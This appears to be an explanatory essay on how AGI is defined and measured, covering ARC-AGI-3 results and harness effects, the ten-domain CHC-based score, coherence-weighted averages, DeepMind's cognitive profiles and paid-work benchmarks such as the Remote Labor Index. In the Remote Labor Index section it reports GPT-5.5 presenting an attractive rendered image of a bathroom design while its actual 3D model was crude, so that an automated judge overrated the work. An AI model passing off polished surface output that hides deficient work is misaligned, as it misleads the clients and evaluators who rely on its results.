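*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives the history of the tests, which the foundation now runs and which Chollet, its co-founder, created. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5%, using models that trained further on each task's examples before answering. OpenAI's o3 then scored 87.5% on another hidden set, and *Understanding and Benchmarking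 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether this showed that o3 was intelligent or that the test was a limited measure of intelligence. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined more rules. People needed about 300 seconds per task, up from 30, and the winning competition entry that year scored 24%.

Accuracy on these tests left out much of what Chollet wanted to measure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

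Practice was also a problem, because a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that leading models had absorbed a lot of ARC material, intentionally or not. While solving a task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's code for colours, in which 3 means green, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test.

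ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or says how to win, so the player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The games contain no words or numbers. The foundation kept 110 of the 135 games private, and made these harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

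The score for each level is (*h*/*a*)², where *h* is the human baseline for the number of actions and *a* is the number the AI took. Credit for beating the baseline is capped. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 40 gets about 6%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more than early ones.

The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each one, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it. So some people can finish each game, but the average person would not necessarily finish them all. The human baseline is also fairly demanding, since it comes only from people who completed the level.

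### Scores on ARC-AGI-3

At release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best AI score, 0.50%, according to the paper's April revision. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%.

From the start, the results depended heavily on the harness. In one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University built. In another game, it scored 0% either way. The foundation took this as evidence that the Duke harness supplied a strategy suited to certain games, and it decided to leave such harnesses out of its official scores.

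OpenAI objected to the official set-up on different grounds. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and used "compaction", which condenses a long interaction so that the model can continue. Neither setting gives the model advice about the games.

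On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, got two scores on the same private games. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, they answer different questions:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What carries over between turns | notes the model chooses to write | the model's hidden reasoning, with compaction |
| What the score is for | comparing models from different companies on equal terms | finding out how a model does with its maker's own context features |
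| Astra's best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | $26,098 | $18,817 |

Only Astra's 62.7% can be compared with other models' scores on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison, 62.7% to 7.8%, is still striking.

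TNW's headline overstates the harness's effect, however. The same two features had roughly tripled Sol's performance, and three times 7.8% is less than 25%, so most of the increase to 99.9% must be due to Astra itself. The harness still mattered a great deal, since Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", well above its best result on the Standard harness.

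There is a case for each number. The Provider Adapter is closer in one respect to the conditions the human players faced, because they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. A person who forgot every thought they hadn't written down would probably play worse too. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed on the Standard harness by deciding for itself what is worth writing down. The higher figure is more informative for a buyer who will use the whole system, which is what Burnell and colleagues recommend testing.

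The small number of actions Astra needed is the stronger evidence of learning. At its maximum reasoning setting on the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called this effectively human parity on the benchmark. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, the foundation expected even an AI that could finish the games to need many more actions than people. Astra wrote itself compact notes on where objects were and how they behaved, then planned from them.

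The result also counts against a claim in the months-old *ARC-AGI-3* paper that AI reasoning still depended on a model already having extensive knowledge of the subject. Such knowledge helps much less in the games than it does with a question about law or chemistry.

Whether Astra learns as efficiently as a person depends on what one counts. The score includes actions taken in the game but not computation or earlier training. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, whereas the foundation paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's definition would also require counting relevant experience, and a low number of actions does not show how many similar games were in a model's training. It is hard to say how to count human childhood or evolution fairly, so this is as much a difficulty for the definition as for Astra.

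ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it had said at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover only a small part of that ability. They have fixed rules, definite goals and a few controls, and nothing changes while the player is thinking. Running a school or looking after a patient has none of these features. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* had raised the same concern about the earlier grids, which might measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Success on such a test can remove only one reason to think a system lacks something people have, though failure can show that it does.

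How much a near-perfect score shows also depends on which games it covers. Strands Agents, a project that makes software for AI agents, has a self-reported score of 99.95% using Claude Opus 5 and its own harness. The foundation has released a program that scores 100% on the public games just by replaying human moves.

### Whether anything is general

Both Chollet's definition and the foundation's use human abilities to set the range of tasks. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject this on the ground that humans are not general either. The group includes Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning. Their argument has roughly four steps:

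1. A general system would have to be able to do, or learn to do, any task whatever, including tasks of no interest to people.
2. Every real system has limited time, memory and energy. It can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of possible tasks, and does best by specialising in some of them.
3. Humans are no exception. Evolution fitted us for the tasks that mattered to our survival, and we seem general to ourselves because we cannot see our blind spots.
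4. So humans are not general, and neither is any machine that anyone could build.

The third step is well supported. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers now play far better. Chollet, who agrees that human intelligence is highly specialised, gives a better example. People shown a few points on a map are very good at finding the shortest route through all of them. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a computer following one of the simplest rules, which is to go to the farthest remaining point each time.

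Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have unlimited resources, which seems right. Hassabis and Musk's reasoning would also apply to a cheap pocket computer, which could run any program if it had unlimited time and memory, but nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason.

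For the second step, Goldfeder and colleagues rely partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no learning or search method beats any other on average across all possible problems. That average weights every problem equally, and the great majority have no pattern to find. Legg and Hutter avoid the theorem by giving simple environments more weight, and the real world also has many regularities. One method can therefore be better than another across a very wide range of realistic tasks. Limited resources still force some trade-offs, but learning one task often helps with others, as arithmetic helps with both accounting and physics.

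The argument depends on its first step, which takes "general" to mean "without any limit". Nobody has to accept that definition. A general store doesn't sell everything, and a general practitioner refers some patients to specialists. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb, but could not survive on the surface of Venus. We still call their fitness general because we have a range of human activities in mind. Similarly, a claim that a system is general is incomplete without a stated range of tasks.

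Goldfeder and colleagues regard "general in a limited sense" as a contradiction. They also call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible, because no finite system could perform strongly in every computable environment. But Legg and Hutter offer a scale, which can be useful even if no system reaches the top.

In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do and could also fill gaps where we have no ability. Progress towards it would mean learning new tasks faster. An advantage of this definition is that it includes tasks beyond human abilities, which a purely human standard leaves out. However, someone still has to choose the range of tasks by deciding which are important. The definition also has the same problem as ARC-AGI-3. A system may learn one kind of task very quickly and another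 hardly at all, so a single measure of learning speed would depend on which tasks the testers picked.

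## Generality as a match to the range of human mental abilities

Measuring how fast a system learns still requires someone to choose what it should learn. One option is the range of human mental abilities, which psychologists have spent more than a century classifying. Some researchers now use this classification to define AGI. They call a system general if it has every ability in the classification at the level of a capable person.

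### The ten-domain AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a percentage score. It defines an AGI as having at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Comparing a system with one person rather than with everyone's combined expertise avoids a problem with the Levels of AGI grid, whose Competent level could require more skills than any individual has. The score leaves out physical abilities and specialised job skills, so a system could reach 100% without being able to carry a tray or audit a company.

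Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built by giving people many different mental tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people do well. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence, or *g*, at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as working out a rule from examples, at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human cognition. Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers, co-wrote their paper, so this endorsement is not independent. Other psychologists have published challenges to the theory.

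One version of CHC has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues drop physical and sensory abilities such as smell, touch and body movement, and group the rest into ten domains. Each domain counts for 10 of the 100 points, because they don't claim to know which abilities matter most in a machine.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
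|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | exam questions on science and history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | finding the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | competition algebra, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | working out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | reversing a list, recalling a set of pictures | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recalling a story after two days of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
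| Long-term memory retrieval | listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | noticing what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribing speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | responding to a flash of colour | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Testers award the points by hand, using sample questions and, for many abilities, a pass mark on an existing benchmark, so two testers may reach different totals. The pass marks also make the score change in jumps. For example, a model earns four points only if it invents answers to fewer than 5% of a set of short factual questions without a web search. GPT-5 earned none of these points, and a model that reduced its rate of invented answers from 40% to 6% would still earn none.

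Full marks would be hard for many educated people too. The science points require top marks in American Advanced Placement exams, which often means doing better than about 80% of the students who sit them. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered all the tested areas, not just someone with a degree. They report no results from adults who took the whole set of tests, so it is unclear how many would get close to 100%.

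These scores are for older models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a year later Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still gave totals for only these two models. The best current systems would probably score above zero on at least one ability where GPT-5 scored zero. That ability is "adaptation", which means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback and noticing when the rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this test to ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra has since done very well.

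### Jagged profiles

GPT-5's row shows a *jagged profile*, in which a system is far better than humans at some tasks and far worse at others. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, like a person who can solve calculus problems but does not remember meeting you yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues test storage in a new session, so that the system cannot reread the earlier conversation.

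Users may not notice such a gap, because developers can work around it by putting a long history of past conversations into the model's input or letting the model search a collection of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality. Long inputs, for example, take a lot of computation and fail on work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

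The results of *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several mental abilities, seem to conflict with the picture of jagged abilities. Models that did well overall did well in most of its seven question categories, and few scored far above or below their overall level in any one of them. But like the common factor in benchmark scores, this result only compares models with one another, so every one of them could still have a jagged profile by human standards.

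### What seeing and hearing contribute

Visual and auditory processing are worth 10 points each. Working memory tasks that use sounds, images or a mixture of formats are worth another 8. These add up to 28, so a system that handles only text could not score more than 72.

Its real limit is lower, because other domains also use pictures and sound. Two of the four points for working out rules are for puzzles that the system has to see. Five other tasks, worth one point each, require it to remember a film, reproduce a diagram, name the objects in a slideshow, sketch designs and move a mouse pointer. Losing these seven points lowers the maximum to 65. Some of the remaining tests also include faces, voices or songs.

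GPT-4 scored none of the 28 points, while GPT-5 scored 12: six for hearing, four for vision and two for working memory. Perception accounts for 12 of the 30 points between the two models. The other 18 came from reasoning (7), mathematics (6), reading and writing (4) and general knowledge (1).

The subscores show that GPT-5's perception was itself uneven:

| | Points GPT-5 earned | Points it missed |
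|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 4 of 4 for transcribing speech, 2 of 3 for its voice | all 3 for telling speech sounds apart, rhythm and music |
| Vision | 2 of 4 for recognising and describing what it sees, 2 of 3 for making images and video | all 3 for reasoning about images and searching them |
| Non-text working memory | 1 of 4 for images, 1 of 2 for mixed formats | both for sounds |

GPT-5 could transcribe speech accurately, but it got no credit for judging whether two nonsense words rhyme or which of two notes is higher. It could describe a photograph but failed tests of mentally rotating a shape or finding a way through a maze.

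Adding perception to a system can raise its score without making the rest of it more capable. To earn the four transcription points, a system must make no more errors than people do on two sets of recordings, one clear and one difficult. A dedicated transcription program, which is plainly narrow AI, could do that. Planning, adaptation and understanding other people's beliefs together also account for four points.

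*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), which rates computer models of analogy and metaphor, also takes its abilities from CHC theory but gives half the weight to sensory and motor abilities. A text-only system could score at most 50% on that scale, compared with 65% to 72% on Hendrycks and colleagues'. Neither weighting follows from CHC theory, which covers how human abilities are related but not how much each should count towards AGI.

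Hearing and sight clearly increase the range of tasks a system can do, but it is less clear that a system needs both to be generally intelligent. Someone deaf from birth would lose most of the hearing points, yet nobody would call that person's intelligence narrow. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every kind of perception to behave intelligently, although they expect each extra one to bring some benefit.

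### How the averaging rule changes the score

Adding up the scores for the ten domains lets strength in one make up for weakness in another, which makes the total a *compensatory* average. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare intelligence to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part, which suggests a different calculation, where the overall score depends on the weakest domain.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues for averages that penalise imbalance. He uses the *generalised mean*, a family of averages with one adjustable number, *p*:

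AGI_p = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten domain scores. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down further. The formula is undefined when *p* is 0, so the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, takes its place. When *p* is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores.

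Suppose there are two domains. One system scores 50% in both, and another scores 90% in one and 10% in the other. Both systems have an arithmetic mean of 50%. The geometric mean is still 50% for the balanced system but 30% for the uneven one, because √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. The uneven system's harmonic mean is lower still, at 18%.

Fourati's combined measure is the average of the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. He applied it to the domain scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5:

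| Averaging rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| *p* = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Combined measure | 7% | 24% |

(Fourati has 58% for GPT-5's arithmetic mean, while Hendrycks and colleagues now give 57%.)

The choice of rule affects how close a system seems to be to AGI. On the same evidence, GPT-5 in 2025 was either more than halfway to AGI or about a quarter of the way, depending on the rule. The choice does not affect what counts as AGI, because a system that scores 100% in every domain scores 100% under every rule.

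The 16% depends heavily on how zeros are replaced and how the domain scores are scaled. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, so its true geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, is zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. The tenth root of one millionth is about 0.25, so the result is about a quarter of what a perfect memory score would give. Using one billionth, whose tenth root is about 0.13, would have given GPT-5 about 8%, even though both values are practically zero as measures of memory. The 16% also requires domain scores that run from 0 to 1. Fourati's formula has them running from 0 to 100, which would give about 10% with the same replacement for zero.

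His combined measure is much less sensitive to the floor. Without one, GPT-5's 24% would fall only to about 22%, because most of that figure comes from values of *p* well above zero, where a single score of zero has a limited effect.

Another weakness of the strict averages is that they depend on how people group the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues treat storing and retrieving long-term memories as two domains, whereas the version of CHC with 16 broad abilities has a single ability for both. Merging the two domains would give GPT-5 a score of 4 out of 20, or 20%, and remove the zero. The geometric mean of the nine resulting domains would then be roughly 55%, even though the model had not changed. A score can also fall without a change in the model. Fourati shows that using a geometric mean within the hearing domain would cut GPT-5's 60% there to almost nothing, because of its zeros for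 rhythm and music.

Fourati thinks his combined measure is more realistic because it is close to some scores on difficult reasoning tests. For example, GPT-5's 24% on this measure is closer than 58% to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support because ARC-AGI-2 tests one kind of reasoning, and a percentage of puzzles solved isn't directly comparable to a percentage of human abilities.

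Whether strengths should compensate for weaknesses depends on the use. An ordinary average is a reasonable guide for someone who wants help with fifty unrelated questions, because they can benefit from an assistant's strengths and ignore its weaknesses. It is less reliable for a job that requires several abilities at once. A system that cannot remember what happened last week would struggle to manage a project, however good its mathematics. A system with full marks in nine domains and none for memory storage would average 90%, but would get about 38% on Fourati's combined measure. Hendrycks and colleagues give the same example and say such a system would have a form of amnesia. They concede that the total can mislead and recommend publishing all ten scores with it.

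Even a strict average cannot correct for abilities that are missing from the tests. Fourati also applied his measure to 17 published benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an arithmetic mean of about 72% and a combined score of 67%. Those benchmarks cover science, coding and video, but not learning that lasts from one session to the next, so a weakness there would not lower the score.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

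Burnell and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, proposed a different approach in March 2026. They produce no total. They would instead give each system a cognitive profile, which shows how it compares with people on ten faculties:

- **Eight basic faculties:** perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses).
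- **Two composite faculties:** problem solving and social cognition, which use several of the basic ones together.

This list comes from several branches of cognitive science, not from CHC theory alone. Attention and metacognition have their own headings, while general knowledge is listed under memory. Hendrycks and colleagues also cover social skills but spread them across several domains. They put recognizing facial expressions under vision and understanding other people's beliefs under reasoning.

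To build a profile, testers would first give the system a broad set of private tasks, each designed to isolate one ability. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, they would report what percentage of those adults the system outperforms and how uncertain that result is.

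The main advantage of the profiles over the ten-domain score is that their human results come from one shared sample. The ten-domain score takes its pass marks from school exams, published benchmarks and clinical tests, which draw on different groups of people. The main disadvantage is that the profiles do not exist yet, as Burnell and colleagues published only hypothetical examples. They also say existing tests have large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

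A profile still needs a rule for combining the results. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and is likely to struggle in some real situations. They suggest that a system above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many situations, and that one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. In each case the system is judged by its weakest faculty, as in the strictest of Fourati's averages. Their approach is still more informative than a single figure, because readers can see which faculty is weak and decide whether it matters for their purpose.

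The two frameworks also treat memory differently. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools when they test long-term storage, and consider looking things up in stored documents a poor substitute for it. Burnell and colleagues want to measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, however it does so. An assistant that saved notes about a user and consulted them a week later might therefore get credit in a DeepMind profile but none in the ten-domain score. This disagreement is important because GPT-5's zero for storage had a large effect on the stricter averages.

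### Speed as an ability or a separate measurement

Hendrycks and colleagues treat speed as one of the ten domains, with a point for each of ten simple skills, such as reading, basic arithmetic and reacting to a signal. A system earns the point if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, and any time it spends "thinking" counts against it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each earned three points, for reading, writing and arithmetic. GPT-5 could also handle images and sound, but too slowly to earn more points.

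Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list of faculties. They say it depends partly on thinking, since a good strategy gets to an answer sooner, but also on the hardware and the network. They propose measuring response time separately, across all the faculties.

Measuring speed separately seems better for judging intelligence. Under the ten-domain score, a company could raise a model's rating by running the same network on faster chips. A model that improves its mathematics by reasoning for longer might lose points for speed, and the total would not show the two changes separately. Hendrycks and colleagues include processing speed because it is one of the broad abilities in CHC theory, and they set out to test the same range of abilities in machines.

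Speed still matters a great deal to users. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to identify a hazard in time to avoid it. An assistant in a spoken conversation also has to respond in time, though less is at stake. Hendrycks and colleagues give one further point, in the hearing domain, for holding a conversation without long delays or too many interruptions. An assistant that did this very badly would lose only 1% of the total score, but most people would stop talking to it.

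### Whether human tests work on machines

Psychologists designed most of these tests for people, and a test can measure one thing in a person and another in a machine. Someone who hears a list of words and repeats it in alphabetical order has to hold the words in mind. A language model that does the same exercise in text still has the whole list in its input when it answers, so full marks don't show that it can remember the words after the list is gone.

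A test may also predict less about a machine than about a person. People who do well on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of visual puzzles that each have a missing piece, usually do well on many other mental tests, but a model trained on similar puzzles may not.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the correlations between abilities seen in people may not hold for AI. That is one reason they give reasoning the same weight as every other domain, even though in people it predicts other abilities especially well. They use Raven's puzzles only to test directly whether a model can find abstract rules, and they wrote two private sets to make training on the answers harder. They define each ability by describing the task rather than by one fixed set of questions, so testers can rephrase questions, use newer tests and withhold credit if a model seems to have memorised the answers.

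These are good precautions against memorisation, but they do not fully answer the objection. Giving every domain equal weight avoids assuming that reasoning matters most, but it still assumes that the ten domains are the right way to divide a machine's abilities. CHC theory groups abilities because people who are good at one tend to be good at the others. If a model can transcribe noisy speech perfectly but cannot tell whether two nonsense words rhyme, a single score for "auditory processing" may not correspond to any real ability of the model.

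Burnell and colleagues discuss the problem as one of *construct validity*, or whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. They recommend varying the format of the tasks, which also helps here. If a model can plan a journey in a multiple-choice test but not when it has to write out the route, its success probably came from the format. They also expect their list of abilities to change, because some human abilities may turn out to be irrelevant to machines, and machines already have some that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers.

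If AGI means a machine that can do what people can do, human abilities are the right list to test, even if the machine's own abilities divide up differently. A general system would have to pass the tests whether or not they revealed how it worked. As with ARC-AGI-3, however, failure is more informative than success, because the tests cover only a sample of what people can do, and a system that passes them may not be able to do the rest.

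That gap matters most when people use the results to predict how a system will perform at work. Burnell and colleagues think a system that cannot plan will probably struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding will probably struggle with complicated dealings with people. But they say researchers still need to establish how much each faculty contributes to practical tasks, and that a company should test a system on the actual work before relying on it.

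## Generality as the ability to do paid work

One can define AGI by the jobs a machine can do instead of by a list of mental abilities. Gubrud did this in 1997 for industrial and military operations. Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, extended the idea to employment in general in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). In a passage reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, he proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass it, AI programs must be able to do the jobs humans ordinarily do. The fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably would measure progress.

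Nilsson listed a sample of 22 job titles from an American job bank, including paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. He expected some colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult, and replied that humans do all of those things. No single person could do all 22 jobs, though, so his standard is the combined ability of a workforce rather than that of an individual.

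The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, where AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It requires less range than Nilsson's test, since "most" work is enough, but better performance, since the systems must outperform people, not just do the job acceptably.

OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a different description, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which refers to ability and doesn't mention work. In April 2026 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

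### What the Charter's wording leaves open

"Most" could refer to jobs, wages or tasks, and the choice can change whether a system counts as AGI. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 60 do physical jobs for $30,000 a year each and 40 do desk jobs for $80,000. An AI that outperforms every desk worker and no physical worker can do 40% of the jobs, but those jobs pay $3.2 million of the $5 million in wages, or 64%. It is therefore AGI if "most" means most wages, but not if it means most jobs.

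Counting tasks gives a different result again. An AI that could do 90% of the tasks in every job, but never the other 10%, could not do any complete job. Employers might still need far fewer people, because they could reorganise the work so that one person did the leftover tasks from several jobs.

Whether physical work counts is just as important. The Levels of AGI grid and the ten-domain score from Hendrycks and colleagues exclude it, but OpenAI's Charter does not, so a system could get full marks on the ten domains and still fall short of OpenAI's definition. Eight of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample are plainly manual, such as dishwasher and hand packer. Another five (security guard, tour guide, retail salesperson, library assistant and lodging manager) usually require someone to be there in person. A person could do the other nine mainly from a desk. Software that mastered those nine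 could do 41% of the full list, but 64% of the list without the eight manual jobs.

Each job title counts once in these percentages, so geographers count as much as shop assistants. Weighting each job by the number of people who do it, or by their total pay, would change the figures again.

"Outperform" could mean doing the work better, faster or more cheaply, and the Charter does not mention cost. Under the AI Impacts survey's more specific definition, high-level machine intelligence has to do every task both better and more cheaply than human workers.

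"Highly autonomous" excludes tools that make workers more productive but still need them to direct each step and check the result. It still allows some supervision, since human employees have managers too, and a reasonable reading is that the system needs no more than a competent employee would. Autonomy is a separate requirement from breadth, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it on its own scale. The Charter combines breadth, performance and autonomy in one threshold, so people can agree that a system has missed it but disagree about why.

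### The Remote Labor Index

The most direct test of paid work is the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the two groups collected 550 projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and kept 240. Each project has the client's brief, the files needed for the work and the finished product that a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

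In one project, the AI has to recreate a client's engagement ring with a stone of a different shape, and supply a 3D model and realistic pictures. In another, it has to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Three trained evaluators compare the result with the professional's work and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The percentage of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

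When the test came out in 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the highest score so far. Scale Labs' leaderboard has no entry for GPT-6 Astra or the later Claude models, which would probably do better.

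Some of the increase comes from more generous test conditions rather than better models. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. The newer models could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and had more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent also criticised each draft until it approved the draft or the budget ran out, and the Center for AI Safety found that this criticism improved the results.

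The length of a project was a poor guide to whether the AI would succeed. The models still could not transcribe music, which can be quick for a professional, but they finished some coding and digital art projects in minutes when a person would have needed hours. The tests of mental abilities showed the same jagged profile.

The results also matter for autonomy, because an employer needs to know which work is good enough to use. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its pass rate for older models matched that of the human evaluators. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted only 6.25%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, although its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Noticing the mismatch requires inspecting the 3D file, which AI agents still do unreliably,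 so for now a person has to check the work.

Even a score of 100% would not satisfy the Charter's definition, because the test leaves out physical labour, work that takes a long time to evaluate and work that requires direct contact with clients. But the automation rate may understate how much writing, coding and analysis AI agents could do, because many of the projects depend on design, video or audio software that is hard for them to operate.

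### GDPval and longer assignments

OpenAI's own test, GDPval, is closer to ordinary office work. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to America's gross domestic product, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). Experts from each occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. When GDPval launched in September 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on just under half the tasks. Models of the same generation scored no more than 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, so estimates of how much work AI can do depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

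OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra. By November 2026 it was using an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments from fields such as consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra. This gain does not show how often the model matches a professional, and outsiders cannot easily check an internal test.

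Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval and the Remote Labor Index for Epoch AI. They expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. An employee often has to find out what the task is, who has the information and whether the plan has changed. High scores would therefore not show that AI could take over whole digital professions.

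In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) aimed to get closer to a real job by giving models work that Epoch AI's own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as the staff do. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%.

That figure is much higher than 15.8%, but Epoch AI gave credit for each requirement a model met, whereas the Remote Labor Index gives credit only if the whole project is acceptable. A report that meets two thirds of a manager's requirements may still be unusable.

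Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, instead interpret economic value as potential AI revenue. They expect the first trillion dollars of it to come from a few sectors, so their benchmark covers fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading but not government, real estate or insurance. The best model scores 12%. This selection of fields makes sense for tracking what AI companies might sell, but it is a poor guide to "most" work because the fields that would pay most for AI may employ relatively few people.

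### Many narrow systems that do most jobs

Both definitions seem to allow a collection of narrow programs to qualify, since Nilsson's refers to "AI programs" and the Charter's to "systems", both in the plural. One program might draft contracts, another read X-rays, a third drive lorries, and so on through most of the economy. Together they could outperform humans at most paid work, even though each could do only one job.

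K. Eric Drexler described a future of roughly this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which he called *comprehensive AI services*. He argued that developers could automate more and more tasks by building services with limited purposes, including services that help develop other services. Together, these services could eventually do anything people want from a general intelligence, without any single agent that does everything or pursues goals of its own.

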